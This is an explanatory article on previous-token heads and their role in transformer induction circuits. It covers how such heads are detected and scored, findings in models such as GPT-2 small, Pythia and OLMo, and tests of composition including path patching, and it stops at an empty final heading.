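# Previous-token heads and their part in the induction circuit

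## What a previous-token head does in the induction circuit

A previous-token head is an attention head in a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that attends mainly to the token just before the current one. This does little by itself, but an induction head in a later layer uses the output to find repeated text and continue it. Together, the two heads form the induction circuit. For example, if "James Bond" has appeared in a document, the circuit makes "Bond" a likely continuation the next time "James" appears, even though many other surnames follow "James" in the training data.

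*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described the circuit, in very small models trained at the AI company Anthropic. Interest grew when *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict better as it gets further into a text. The evidence for this is strong in small models but mostly correlational in large ones.

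### The parts of a transformer that the circuit uses

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000. The model turns each token into a vector, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at each position into probabilities for the next token.

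Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, and in GPT-type models they move it only from earlier positions to later ones. At each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the stream. The dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position or an earlier one is an attention score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, giving a position with score s a weight of e^s divided by the sum of e^score over all visible positions. The full table of weights is the attention pattern. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream at the current position.

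Elhage and colleagues regroup these operations into two. The query and key weights affect the head only through their product, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output weights affect it only through their product, the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. One can therefore know a head's full attention pattern without knowing what it writes.

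A later head can use the output of earlier heads, because they have already added it to the residual stream it reads. In Q-composition, an earlier head's output changes the later head's queries, and in K-composition it changes the keys. Both affect where the later head attends. In V-composition, it changes the values, which affects what the later head copies. The standard induction circuit needs only K-composition.

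### Two definitions

Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022) defines a previous-token head as an attention head that attends to the previous token. Nanda adds that this describes only the attention pattern, and so only the QK circuit, and implies nothing about what the head writes. He also calls the definition fuzzy, because most such heads don't always attend to the previous token, or do so only partly, for example with 0.8 of their attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one. Informally, the name applies to any head that seems mainly to attend one position back. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) still uses the term in much the same way, applying it to head 1 in layer 1 of its model because that head, on average, places most of its attention on the previous position.

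Olsson and colleagues use the term to describe a head's OV circuit as well as its attention pattern. They say the head "copies information from the previous token into the next token".

A head can meet Nanda's definition and be useless for induction. One of the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined has a head that attends to either the present or the previous token, but no induction head can use its output because no layer follows it. In deeper models, the failure can be less obvious. A head might attend to the previous token but copy only some property of it. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words. A head might also copy the token's whole identity into directions of the residual stream that no induction head reads.

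In three models of about a billion active parameters, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found 8 or 9 previous-token heads at a strict threshold and only 3 or 4 induction heads. Some of the extra heads may attend to the previous token without copying information from it, but they could also all be in use, since several previous-token heads can feed one induction head. The number of heads that look one position back is therefore not the number of working induction circuits, and it is safest to establish the copying separately for each head.

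### The circuit step by step

Nanda's glossary explains the circuit using the sequence A1 B1 … A2. The letters stand for tokens and the numbers mark their occurrences, so A1 and A2 are two positions holding the same token, and B1 comes directly after A1. In the example above, A is "James" and B is "Bond".

1. At position B1, the previous-token head attends to A1. It does so purely because of where A1 is, and would attend there whatever the token was.
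2. The head's OV circuit reads the token A at A1 and adds a tag to the residual stream at B1, which amounts to "the token before me is A". The stream at B1 now holds both B and the tag.
3. At position A2, the induction head forms a query from the current token, A. This query matches keys built from the tag "the token before me is A". B1 has that tag, so the induction head attends from A2 to B1.
4. The induction head's OV circuit reads the token B at B1 and adds to the stream at A2 a vector that raises the probability of B as the next token.

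Step 1 requires a head that can attend to a token at a fixed distance. This is straightforward with rotary position encoding, a popular scheme in which attention scores depend on relative position. For models that use sinusoidal position vectors, Elhage and colleagues point out that moving by one position is the same as multiplying by a rotation matrix, and the QK circuit can contain that rotation.

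The tag in step 2 has to differ from the ordinary vector for A. If the head added that vector to the stream at B1, later heads would have trouble distinguishing "this position holds A" from "this position follows A". *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes the previous-token head as copying the token "after a remapping". This remapping can be random. In their simplified two-layer model, Bietti and colleagues froze the first head's value and output matrices at random values. A large random matrix sends each token's vector to a new one nearly at right angles to the original, so every token gets a distinct tag without training, and only the second head has to learn to recognise it.

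The induction head finds B1 entirely through the tag that the previous-token head left there. B itself matters only in step 4, as the token to copy, so the circuit works even on pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. When the current token has no earlier copy, those heads attend to the first position of the text and do nothing. Nanda notes that when there are several earlier copies, an induction head typically spreads its attention over the tokens that came after each of them.

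The previous-token head tags every position with the token before it, including the great majority of positions whose tags will never match a later token.

### Why one layer is not enough

Step 3 works only because B1 already carries information about the token before it. At the start of a standard transformer, the stream at B1 holds only the token B and perhaps its position. A head computes the score between two positions from their contents, as Olsson and colleagues explain, so a first-layer head at A2 can't favour B1 for coming after an A. An earlier head must first add to the stream at B1 the information that the previous token was A.

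One-layer models copy more crudely. Their heads attend back to tokens that could plausibly come next according to the statistics of the training data, and raise the probability of those tokens. After "James", for example, a head might raise the probability of an earlier "Bond" because the pair is common, but it would not do this for a pair of random tokens.

Bietti and colleagues compared one-layer and two-layer transformers on artificial text. They generated character sequences with letter-pair statistics taken from Shakespeare, except that a few trigger characters each had a fixed successor within a sequence. They chose these successors afresh for every sequence, so a model could identify them only from earlier in the sequence. After a trigger's first appearance, a two-layer transformer predicted its successor with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same characters in every sequence,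 and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached around 55%.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the task on inputs of length n only if its size grows at least in proportion to n. Size means the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of numerical precision. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of n.

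The argument uses a game from communication theory. Alice has a string of k bits, Bob has a number i, and Bob must name Alice's i-th bit after one message from her. To guarantee that he can, her message needs at least k bits. The two players' inputs can be combined into a sequence for an induction task. Alice's bits fill every second position. Bob puts a question mark before the i-th bit and a 0 before each of the others, then adds another question mark at the end. The correct induction output at the end is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is Alice's i-th bit. In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a ratio of sums whose terms each depend on a single token. Alice can therefore add up the terms for her tokens and send Bob the totals, in a message whose length is proportional to the model's size. Bob adds his own terms and computes the model's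 output. If the model solves the task, this gives him the i-th bit, so the message must have at least k bits and the model's size must grow at least in proportion to k.

The theorem describes how a model's size must grow with the length of its input, and it restricts models of ordinary size less than it may seem to. A one-layer model with 12 heads, an embedding dimension of 768 and 16-bit precision has a size of about 147,000 by this measure, far more than the 2,048 tokens of context that Elhage and colleagues used, so the theorem doesn't rule out induction there. The case against it rests on the simpler argument about scores and on the finding of Olsson and colleagues that induction heads never formed in their one-layer models during training. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a manual of hand-built transformers, assumes the same limit and builds its induction heads from more than one layer.

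The restriction is specific to the standard architecture. When Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that each key could mix in the previous position's key, one-layer models also showed the jump in in-context learning.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) states that the induction head must be in a later layer than the previous-token head, both in its own small models and in large ones. The two layers don't have to be adjacent. Whatever a head adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component removes it, so an induction head in layer 4 can read a tag from layer 1, a case Nanda mentions.

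### The matching term in the QK circuit

Elhage and colleagues write the circuit's contribution to the induction head's attention scores as a single term:

Id ⊗ A^(h-1) ⊗ W

The symbol ⊗ is a tensor product, which joins operations that act on different things. The first factor describes how information moves between positions on the query side, the second how it moves on the key side, and the third how the two sides combine into a score.

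Id is the identity. Nothing moves on the query side, so the query represents the token at the current position, A2 in the trace.

A^(h-1) is the attention pattern of the previous-token head. The superscript "h-1" is a label, not an exponent, for a head that looks one position back. This head moves information forward one position on the key side, so the key at B1 represents the token at the preceding position, A1.

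W is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, giving a score to each pair. For induction it should be high where the two tokens are the same and low elsewhere. Multiplied out, and leaving aside the rescaling step called layer normalisation, it is

W = W_E^T · W_QK · W_OV · W_E

where W_E turns tokens into vectors, W_OV is the OV circuit of the previous-token head, and W_QK is the QK circuit of the induction head. From right to left: take the earlier token, copy it as the first head does, and compare the result with the current token as the second head does.

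For a current position i and a candidate position j, the whole term comes to

score(i, j) = Σ_m A(j, m) · W(token at i, token at m)

where A(j, m) is the previous-token head's attention from j to m. If that head attends perfectly, the sum collapses to W(token at i, token at j−1), which is high exactly when the token before the candidate equals the current token.

The formula also shows how the two definitions differ. Nanda's definition constrains only the attention pattern, A^(h-1). The copying that Olsson and colleagues describe is part of W, as W_OV. If a head writes nothing that the induction head can read, W is flat and the term contributes nothing, however sharp the attention pattern. Composition scores, a common test for links between heads, estimate from the weights how strongly one head reads what another has written.

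Elhage and colleagues call this the minimal way to build an induction head, and trained models often go beyond it. Some two-layer models also develop a head that attends a little further back. This allows a term that shifts the query side by one position and the key side by two, comparing the token before the current one with the token two before the candidate. The induction head can then attend more strongly to positions where the two preceding tokens match the current token and the one before it.

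### How much a blurred head costs

Real previous-token heads are rarely perfect. The following example uses invented scores to illustrate how much this can weaken induction. Suppose the induction head at A2 can attend to 50 positions, including its own, and one of them, B1, comes after an earlier A. Suppose also that W gives a score of 8 to a pair of identical tokens and 0 to any other pair, and that nothing else affects attention.

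With a perfect previous-token head, B1 scores 8 and the other 49 positions score 0. The softmax gives B1 a share of e^8/(e^8 + 49), or about 0.98.

Nanda's 0.8/0.2 head tags B1 more weakly, so B1's score falls to 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The head also uses its remaining 0.2 to tag each position with its own token. A1 and A2 both hold A, so each scores 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, though neither is the right answer. B1's share becomes e^6.4/(e^6.4 + 2e^1.6 + 47), about 0.91. Diverting a fifth of the first head's attention therefore reduces the second head's attention to B1 by only about seven percentage points.

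That tolerance depends on the length of the text and on how far the blur goes:

| Previous-token head | Score at B1 | Score at A1 and A2 | Share of B1, 50 positions | Share of B1, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 8 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 previous, 0.2 current | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 previous, 0.5 current | 4 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

With 1,000 positions, the many zero scores add up, and the 0.8/0.2 head leaves B1 with only about a third of the attention. Larger weights in the induction head can fix this. Doubling the match score from 8 to 16 brings B1's share back above 0.99. With the evenly split head, however, B1 ties with the two positions that hold A, so in this set-up its share can't rise above one third, however high the match score.

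Attention that falls on partial matches can still be useful. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random sequences in which each token depended on the two before it. They compared these models with a hand-built circuit whose match scores were so large that only exact matches counted. That circuit predicted poorly on short sequences, where exact matches are rare. The trained models without a special start token had moderate match scores, which left some attention on partial matches, and they came close to the best possible predictor.

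## How to find previous-token heads, and where they turn up

An attention pattern has a row for each current position and a column for each position it can attend to. The main diagonal holds the attention that each token pays to itself, and the line just below it holds the attention paid to the token before. A previous-token head has most of its weight on that second line, which makes it one of the easiest heads to find:

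1. Generate sequences of random tokens. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, drew 100 tokens uniformly from the vocabulary and repeated them once. Previous-token heads don't need the repeat, but with it the same run also picks out induction heads.
2. Collect some ordinary text of similar length.
3. Run the model on both and save every head's attention pattern.
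4. For each head, average the entries just below the main diagonal. With n positions numbered from 0, and A(i, j) for the attention from i to j, this gives the previous-token score: Σ A(i, i−1) / (n−1), summed from i = 1 to n−1.
5. Rank the heads by score and look at the full patterns of the top ones.

A perfect previous-token head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores slightly above 0, because early positions have few tokens to attend to. It scores about 0.025 on 200 tokens and 0.06 on 64 tokens.

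The test uses random tokens to rule out attention that depends on what the tokens are. In ordinary text, neighbouring tokens often belong together, and a head can attend one position back for that reason alone. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from one line break to an earlier one. Random sequences rarely contain such pairs, so a high score on them has to come mostly from position.

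Testing on ordinary text is still necessary because it shows what the head does in normal use. Luger and colleagues warn that a head's behaviour on narrow data rarely matches its behaviour on the full range of text. Their free tool, also called HeadVis, plots heads by various measures and shows where they attend in real passages.

*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) uses a related test. A head is positional if its attention stays on the same positions when the input tokens change places, and symbolic if its attention moves with the tokens.

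### Scoring with TransformerLens

Researchers often use the open-source library TransformerLens to find these heads. Version 3.0, announced in April (TransformerLens, 2026), supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. The code in the library's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* scores heads for induction by running the model on ten sequences of 50 random tokens, each repeated once, and averaging each head's attention to the token 49 positions back. Changing the offset to one position back gives the previous-token score.

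The library also has a ready-made head detector, and TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) reproduces its source code. The detector compares each attention pattern with a template, which for previous-token heads has ones just below the main diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It offers two measures:

- "mul", the default, multiplies the pattern by the template entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the head's total attention. This is the previous-token score times (n−1)/n, so a perfect head gets 0.99 on 100 tokens.
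- "abs" takes the absolute difference between pattern and template at every entry, adds these up, divides by n and subtracts the result from 1.

The documentation recommends "abs" for precise work, but "abs" and "mul" rank previous-token heads identically. Attention missing from the diagonal counts twice under "abs", once where it is missing and once where it went instead, so "abs" equals 2 × "mul" − 1 + 1/n. The two measures can rank heads differently only with other templates, such as one that assigns 0.8 to the previous token and 0.2 to the current one.

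Excluding attention to the first token or the current token can be misleading under "mul", because the detector also removes that attention from the total. With current-token attention excluded, a head that splits its attention evenly between the previous and current tokens gets a perfect score, even though it scored badly in the worked example above. The April 2026 code also has a bug. If the user passes a list of texts and names a built-in template, the detector silently ignores the exclusions and the choice of measure, and scores each text with the default settings. Scoring the texts one at a time avoids this.

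### Heads in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, is the usual test case. Wang and colleagues studied how it finishes a sentence that names two people and then has one of them give something away. The model correctly predicts the other person's name. Induction heads play a part in this, and when the researchers searched for earlier heads that affected the induction heads' keys, they found heads 4.11 and 2.2. On random tokens, the same two had the highest previous-token scores of all 144 heads. The first search measured effects on the model's output, while the second measured only attention and used completely different text, so their agreement is good evidence that these are general-purpose previous-token heads.

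Further down the ranking, no clear boundary separates previous-token heads from other heads. On ordinary prompts, 69 of the 144 heads attend more, on average, to the previous position than to the position at any other fixed distance. Head 4.11 is far ahead of the rest, and the distance it attends to second most gets only about 1% as much attention as the previous position. The figure is 18% for head 5.6 and 33% for heads 3.3 and 2.2. Head 2.2 is joint third by this measure but second by another.

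### Heads in larger and newer models

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* covers three 16-layer models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Each model was run on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contained a random pair A B among filler tokens and ended with a second A. The screen measured each head's attention from that final A to six kinds of target, including the previous token, the current token and the first token. A head counted as a previous-token head if the previous token was its strongest class and its selectivity, a ratio examined below, was at least 100.

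| Model | Heads in total | Previous-token heads | Four strongest, with selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 8 | L3H5 (98 million), L6H3 (1.1 million), L3H6 (770), L1H3 (374) |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 9 | L11H10 (10,477), L0H5 (654), L1H2 (486), L0H6 (239) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 8 | L8H10 (5,178), L0H1 (2,369), L6H6 (2,088), L8H13 (605) |

The paper places these heads mainly in layers 0 to 3. Seven of the twelve in the table are in those layers, but the strongest heads in OLMo and OLMoE are later. OLMo's three induction heads are in layers 2, 4 and 12, so L11H10 comes too late to contribute to the first two. Pythia's L3H5 comes before all three of that model's induction heads. Removing all the previous-token heads together nearly eliminated induction in each model, so we can't tell from this which of them mattered.

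The paper also suggests that every model has exactly one extreme previous-token head. Its three smaller models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, each have one head with a selectivity above 20,000, in layers 6, 3 and 5. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small also fits this pattern. Pythia 1B does not, because it has two heads with a selectivity above a million. Neither does OLMoE, whose top three heads are within a factor of three of each other.

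Multi-head latent attention, introduced in DeepSeek-V2, saves memory by compressing keys and values into one small shared vector. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 24-layer model of this kind with 114 million parameters and scored its 192 heads on 50 passages from simple children's stories, each 64 tokens long. They report previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5, but their three highest-scoring heads are L3H3 (0.971), L10H6 (0.953) and L2H2 (0.948), which include one in layer 10. All five induction heads they detected are in layer 12, so even the layer-10 head is early enough to feed them. They did not test these scores on random tokens, but attention between related neighbouring tokens is unlikely to produce scores this high on its own.

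### What the selectivity ratio can tell us

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* defines selectivity as a head's attention to the target divided by a baseline of 1/(T − k), where T is the number of tokens in context and k the number of target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, the baseline is 1/255, and since attention can't exceed 1, selectivity can't exceed 255. The table above has values up to 98 million, so the printed formula can't have produced them.

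A likely explanation is that the calculation used each head's measured attention to other positions as the baseline, as the paper does for its smallest model. If a head puts a share p of its attention on the previous token and the baseline is the average over the other 255 positions, then

selectivity = 255p / (1 − p)

This ratio has no upper limit. A head with p = 0.99 scores about 25,000 and one with p = 0.9999 scores about 2.5 million, though the two would do nearly the same job in an induction circuit. Pythia's L3H5 would have a p within three millionths of 1. The ratio can be used to rank heads, but not to measure how much better one is than another.

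It also makes the threshold look stricter than it is. A selectivity of 100 corresponds to p = 0.28 with the measured baseline, or 0.39 with the printed formula. OLMo's fourth-strongest head, at 239, would have just under half its attention on the previous token. The counts of 8 and 9 therefore probably include some heads that spread much of their attention over other tokens, and a plain previous-token score for each head would have been more informative.

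### Where the positional information comes from

GPT-2 has 1,024 learned position vectors, one for each place in its context window, and adds the matching one to each token's vector before the first layer. A head could find the previous token by matching each position vector to the one before it. That seems to be how head L0H3 works in a small two-layer model supplied with TransformerLens. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* reports that L0H3 puts all its attention on the previous token when the model receives only position vectors, and all of it on the special marker at the beginning of the text when the model receives only token vectors. When the model receives both, the head divides its attention mainly between those two places, and about 0.07 goes to each neighbour of the previous token.

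Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small works less directly. Giving each group of ten neighbouring positions the average of their position vectors barely changes the head's attention pattern. But preventing every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3 disrupts the head. It must therefore get much of its information from what earlier layers have written to the residual stream.

Some of that information seems to come from rougher previous-token heads, including 2.2 and 3.3, which combine three effects:

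- Among nearby positions, later ones get higher attention scores.
- The model blocks attention to future positions, which leaves the current token as the latest one available.
- These heads give a low score to tokens that match the current one, which pushes the current token down and leaves the previous token on top.

Head 4.11 appears to combine the outputs of earlier heads into a much sharper attention pattern. It works less well when the same token occurs twice in a row, as expected if those earlier heads identify the current token partly by its content. The two heads that Wang and colleagues found therefore probably work differently, and one may partly depend on the other.

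Rotary position encoding makes it easier for a head to attend to the previous token. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, explain how to build a previous-token head using these rotations. Every position has the same key, and the query is that key rotated by one step. After the encoding has rotated both, the query lines up exactly with the key one position back.

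With only the fastest pair, the score at distance d is proportional to cos(d − 1). This is 1 for the previous token and 0.54 for the tokens on either side of it, but it rises to 0.96 again seven tokens back, where the rotation has nearly completed a circle. Adding the next-fastest pair helps distinguish the two positions, because it turns by about 0.93 radians per token and its value seven tokens back is only 0.76. Larger weights then widen the remaining gaps between scores, and Barbero and colleagues prove that the pattern can be made as sharp as desired.

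They also found that Google's Gemma 7B does something close to this. The model mostly relies on slow pairs, but heads 5 and 8 in its first layer use the fast ones heavily and attend by position. Their example of a previous-token head comes from the same layer. Because rotary encoding acts inside every head, a head can attend by position without help from an earlier layer, which fits the presence of previous-token heads in layer 0 of OLMo and OLMoE. The latent-attention model probably works this way too. Its shared vector carries little information about position, but each head has a separate rotary part that bypasses that vector.

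A newer method looks for positional heads without running the model. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much the rotation can change a head's QK circuit, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Induction heads score low in all four models tested, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74, as expected of heads that match content. Previous-token heads should score high, but Bento didn't test them. The measure also describes only what a head could do with position, so a high score doesn't show that the head attends one position back.

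### Common errors

Classifying a head from a single query position can mislabel it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* used only the last of 256 positions, then repeated the classification at five positions in its 124-million-parameter model. Only 7 of 9 previous-token labels held at all five. Most of the inconsistent labels involved confusion with heads that attend to the current token. The paper doesn't report a similar systematic check for the three larger models. Averaging over all positions largely solves the problem, and the main diagonal of the attention matrix shows how much attention stays on the current token.

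Attention to the first token is harder to interpret. Many heads attend to it when they are otherwise inactive, and it is the strongest class for 54% to 78% of heads in the three larger models. A previous-token head that does this half the time gets a mediocre score. It may still be useful for induction, because attention to the first token adds the same tag at every position and so doesn't favour any wrong candidate. In the earlier example with 50 positions, a head with half its attention on the first token would leave B1 with a share of about 0.53, compared with 0.26 if that half had stayed on the current token. Excluding the first token from the score corrects for this, but it also gives a perfect score to a head that puts 95% of its attention on the first token and only 5% on the previous token, so it is best to report both versions.

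Results from the start of a text can also be misleading. In the two-layer model, position vectors alone don't make L0H3 attend from position 1 back to position 0. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* also compared sequences with and without the usual opening marker. When the sequence began with the marker followed by A B, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055 after a later A. When the marker was missing and A was at position 0, the probability fell to about 0.000007. Either head in the circuit could be the cause, and a plausible explanation is that the model was trained on texts that begin with the marker. Test sequences should begin the way the training texts did, and leaving the first few positions out of the average is sensible.

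## How to test whether a previous-token head feeds an induction head

An attention pattern shows which tokens a head attends to, but not whether any later component uses what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the attended position. This shows how much the head moves from that position, which is often close to nothing when a head attends to the first token by default. Even when the output is large, later components may not use it. To test whether an induction head does, one can inspect the weights of both heads, or alter the running model and see how its predictions change.

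### Reading the link from the weights

The cheapest test needs no text at all. The K-composition score measures how strongly the keys of a later head, h2, read what an earlier head, h1, writes:

score = ||W_QK(h2) · W_OV(h1)||_F / (||W_QK(h2)||_F · ||W_OV(h1)||_F)

The symbol ||·||_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries in a matrix. The numerator is zero if h1 writes only in directions that don't affect h2's keys. Dividing by the two separate norms stops a head from scoring high just because its weights are large.

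Random matrices also overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. In GPT-2 small, where each head has 64 dimensions and the residual stream has 768, that baseline is about 1/√768, or 0.036. The highest realistic score is only 1/√64, or 0.125, which occurs when both heads use all 64 of their dimensions equally and the two sets of dimensions line up perfectly.

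The best-known diagram of these scores was wrong. It showed a two-layer model in which only one first-layer head, the previous-token head, composed with anything in the second layer. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the library that had computed the scores. The library reordered products of matrices to save time. AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, but their Frobenius norms can differ. For example, if A's only nonzero entry is a 1 in its top right corner and B's is a 1 in its top left corner, AB is zero and BA is not.

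The faulty score was large only when the later head's keys read what the earlier head wrote and the later head's queries read the directions the earlier head had copied from. An induction head needs both because it compares a copied token with the current one, so the bug highlighted the induction link and hid other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it also shows two of the induction heads reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

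A high score shows that the keys depend on the earlier head's output, but not that the induction head uses it to find matching tokens. To test this, Elhage and colleagues examine the eigenvalues of W, the token-by-token table from the matching term described earlier. If W gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens, its eigenvalues should be mostly positive, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive ones. In their two-layer model, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive for all the induction heads. They had picked out these heads by their high K-composition, but high K-composition doesn't make the eigenvalues positive, so the test adds evidence. Olsson and colleagues found that this measure agreed well with how heads behaved on repeated random text, at least in small models without MLP layers (the layers between attention layers that process each position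 separately).

The plain score stops being useful in GPT-2 small. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that pairs of heads that earlier experiments had connected didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. One possible reason is that the score can miss a narrow but important channel. For example, if two heads share exactly one of their 64 equally strong dimensions and are orthogonal in the rest, their score is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is less than half the random baseline.

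Merullo and colleagues tried to solve this by splitting each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and scoring the components separately. No component stood out for the previous-token head 4.11 and the induction head 5.5. The method did work for two other kinds of link. For instance, one component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average for Q-composition with head 9.9.

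That is weak evidence against a link between the two. The method succeeded on heads that pass on something simple, such as which of two names to avoid, and one direction is enough for that. A previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which probably takes many directions, so there may be no single component to find. The score also leaves out anything that reaches the induction head through an MLP layer. Wang and colleagues intervened on the running model and found that 4.11 does affect the keys of induction heads. In a model of this size or larger, the composition score can suggest pairs to test, but a low score shouldn't rule a pair out.

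### Replacing attention with an ideal pattern

If a head works by attending to the previous token, replacing its attention pattern with one that attends only to the previous token should barely reduce the model's performance. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reports this test in a comment printed with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. The group had trained two-layer models without MLP layers, and these models often had one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second.

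The result is a share of the loss (the model's prediction error) that the head normally saves:

share recovered = (loss without the head − loss with the ideal pattern) / (loss without the head − original loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00 and removing a head raises it to 3.50. If replacing the head's attention pattern with the ideal pattern gives a loss of 3.005, the replacement recovers 99% of the head's effect on the loss.

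The previous-token head did recover 99%, so the attention it normally gives to other positions is of almost no value to the model. But this figure covers every use of the head's output, whether by the induction head, by another head or directly in the prediction, so it can't show where the output goes. For that, the evidence comes from the weights, where Scherlis found that K-composition with the previous-token head dominates the induction head's QK circuit. The previous-token head copies the token into a new part of the residual stream, and the induction head's QK circuit translates it back for comparison with ordinary token vectors. This copy is the tag described in the first section, found in trained models.

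The ideal pattern for the induction head attended to the token after an exact earlier copy of the current token, or to the first token if there was no such copy. This recovered about 65% of the head's value. Adding a search for earlier copies of both the current token and the one before it recovered another 10 percentage points, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

The 99% and the 65% can't be multiplied to give a score for the whole circuit, because each is a share of the effect of removing a different head.

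### Path patching

Path patching tests the connection between the two heads. Wang and colleagues introduced it to measure how one head affects the keys, queries or values of another. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended it to any set of paths through a model and applied it to induction in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). Their two-layer model has eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. They judged from the attention patterns that head 0.0 was a previous-token head and that heads 1.5 and 1.6 were induction heads.

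The test works as follows:

1. Take a passage of text and a second, unrelated passage from the same source.
2. Treat the model as a collection of paths from input to output, each with its own copy of the input.
3. Give the real passage to the paths that the hypothesis counts as important, and the unrelated passage to all the others.
4. Measure how far the loss on each token moves, in either direction, and average the results.
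5. Compare this with the change when every path through the two induction heads receives the unrelated passage. Here that change was 0.702 per token.

A hypothesis explains 100% if the loss on every token stays the same, and 0% if it does no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues began with the textbook circuit and tested its parts separately. In the notation used earlier, the induction head's values should depend only on the token at B1, its queries only on the token at A2, and its keys only on what head 0.0 writes at B1. These claims explained 64%, 49% and 53% respectively. Together they explained only 28%, so the researchers added paths in stages:

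| Paths counted as important | Explained |
|---|---|
| The textbook circuit | 28% |
| Also other first-layer heads, where they carry the same tokens | 49% |
| Also a few more earlier tokens, for queries and keys | 55% |
| Also the candidate token itself, for the keys of head 1.5 | 74% |

The largest gain came from the first addition. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, and the induction heads seem to read that token from these heads' outputs as well as directly from the residual stream. This makes the circuit more complicated but doesn't change the basic algorithm. The next gain involves another first-layer head, 0.6, which attends to several recent tokens.

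The last gain has little to do with induction. Head 1.5 also attends to tokens that are generally likely to be repeated, such as names, regardless of what came before them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this parroting. They found it by checking which tokens the third version of the hypothesis got wrong. These included later mentions of "Newport" in a profile of the musician Jon Batiste.

The low score of 28% is therefore not good evidence against the previous-token link. The textbook circuit scores low partly because it leaves out other things the same heads do. The published errors and baselines imply that the third version explains about 76% on tokens where induction helps, compared with 46% on tokens where copying any earlier token helps and 44% overall. The overall baseline for these figures is lower than 0.702, so they probably cover head 1.5 alone.

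The scoring is also strict because it counts any change in a prediction as an error, even if the prediction gets better. In an average loss, better and worse predictions would cancel out. Redwood's earlier replication probably used average loss, which could partly explain why a simple rule did so much better there.

A high score shows that the chosen paths are enough, but other paths may also be in use. If five heads write the same tag and any three are sufficient, a hypothesis that names only three could explain nearly everything, even though the induction head reads all five. A useful complement is the reverse experiment, which gives the unrelated text only to the path from the previous-token head to the induction head's keys and leaves everything else unchanged. If induction gets much worse, the induction head depends on that path. Wang and colleagues used this version of the test when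 they found heads 4.11 and 2.2.

Gradients give a faster approximation because they estimate the effects of many small changes at once. However, Elhage and colleagues point out that they can miss the link between a previous-token head and an induction head. When the induction head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change in the key hardly affects that attention, so a gradient may reveal less of the previous-token head's contribution when the circuit works well. At an attention share of 0.98, the share changes by only about 0.02 per unit of score, compared with 0.25 at a share of one half.

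### Matching on more than one earlier token

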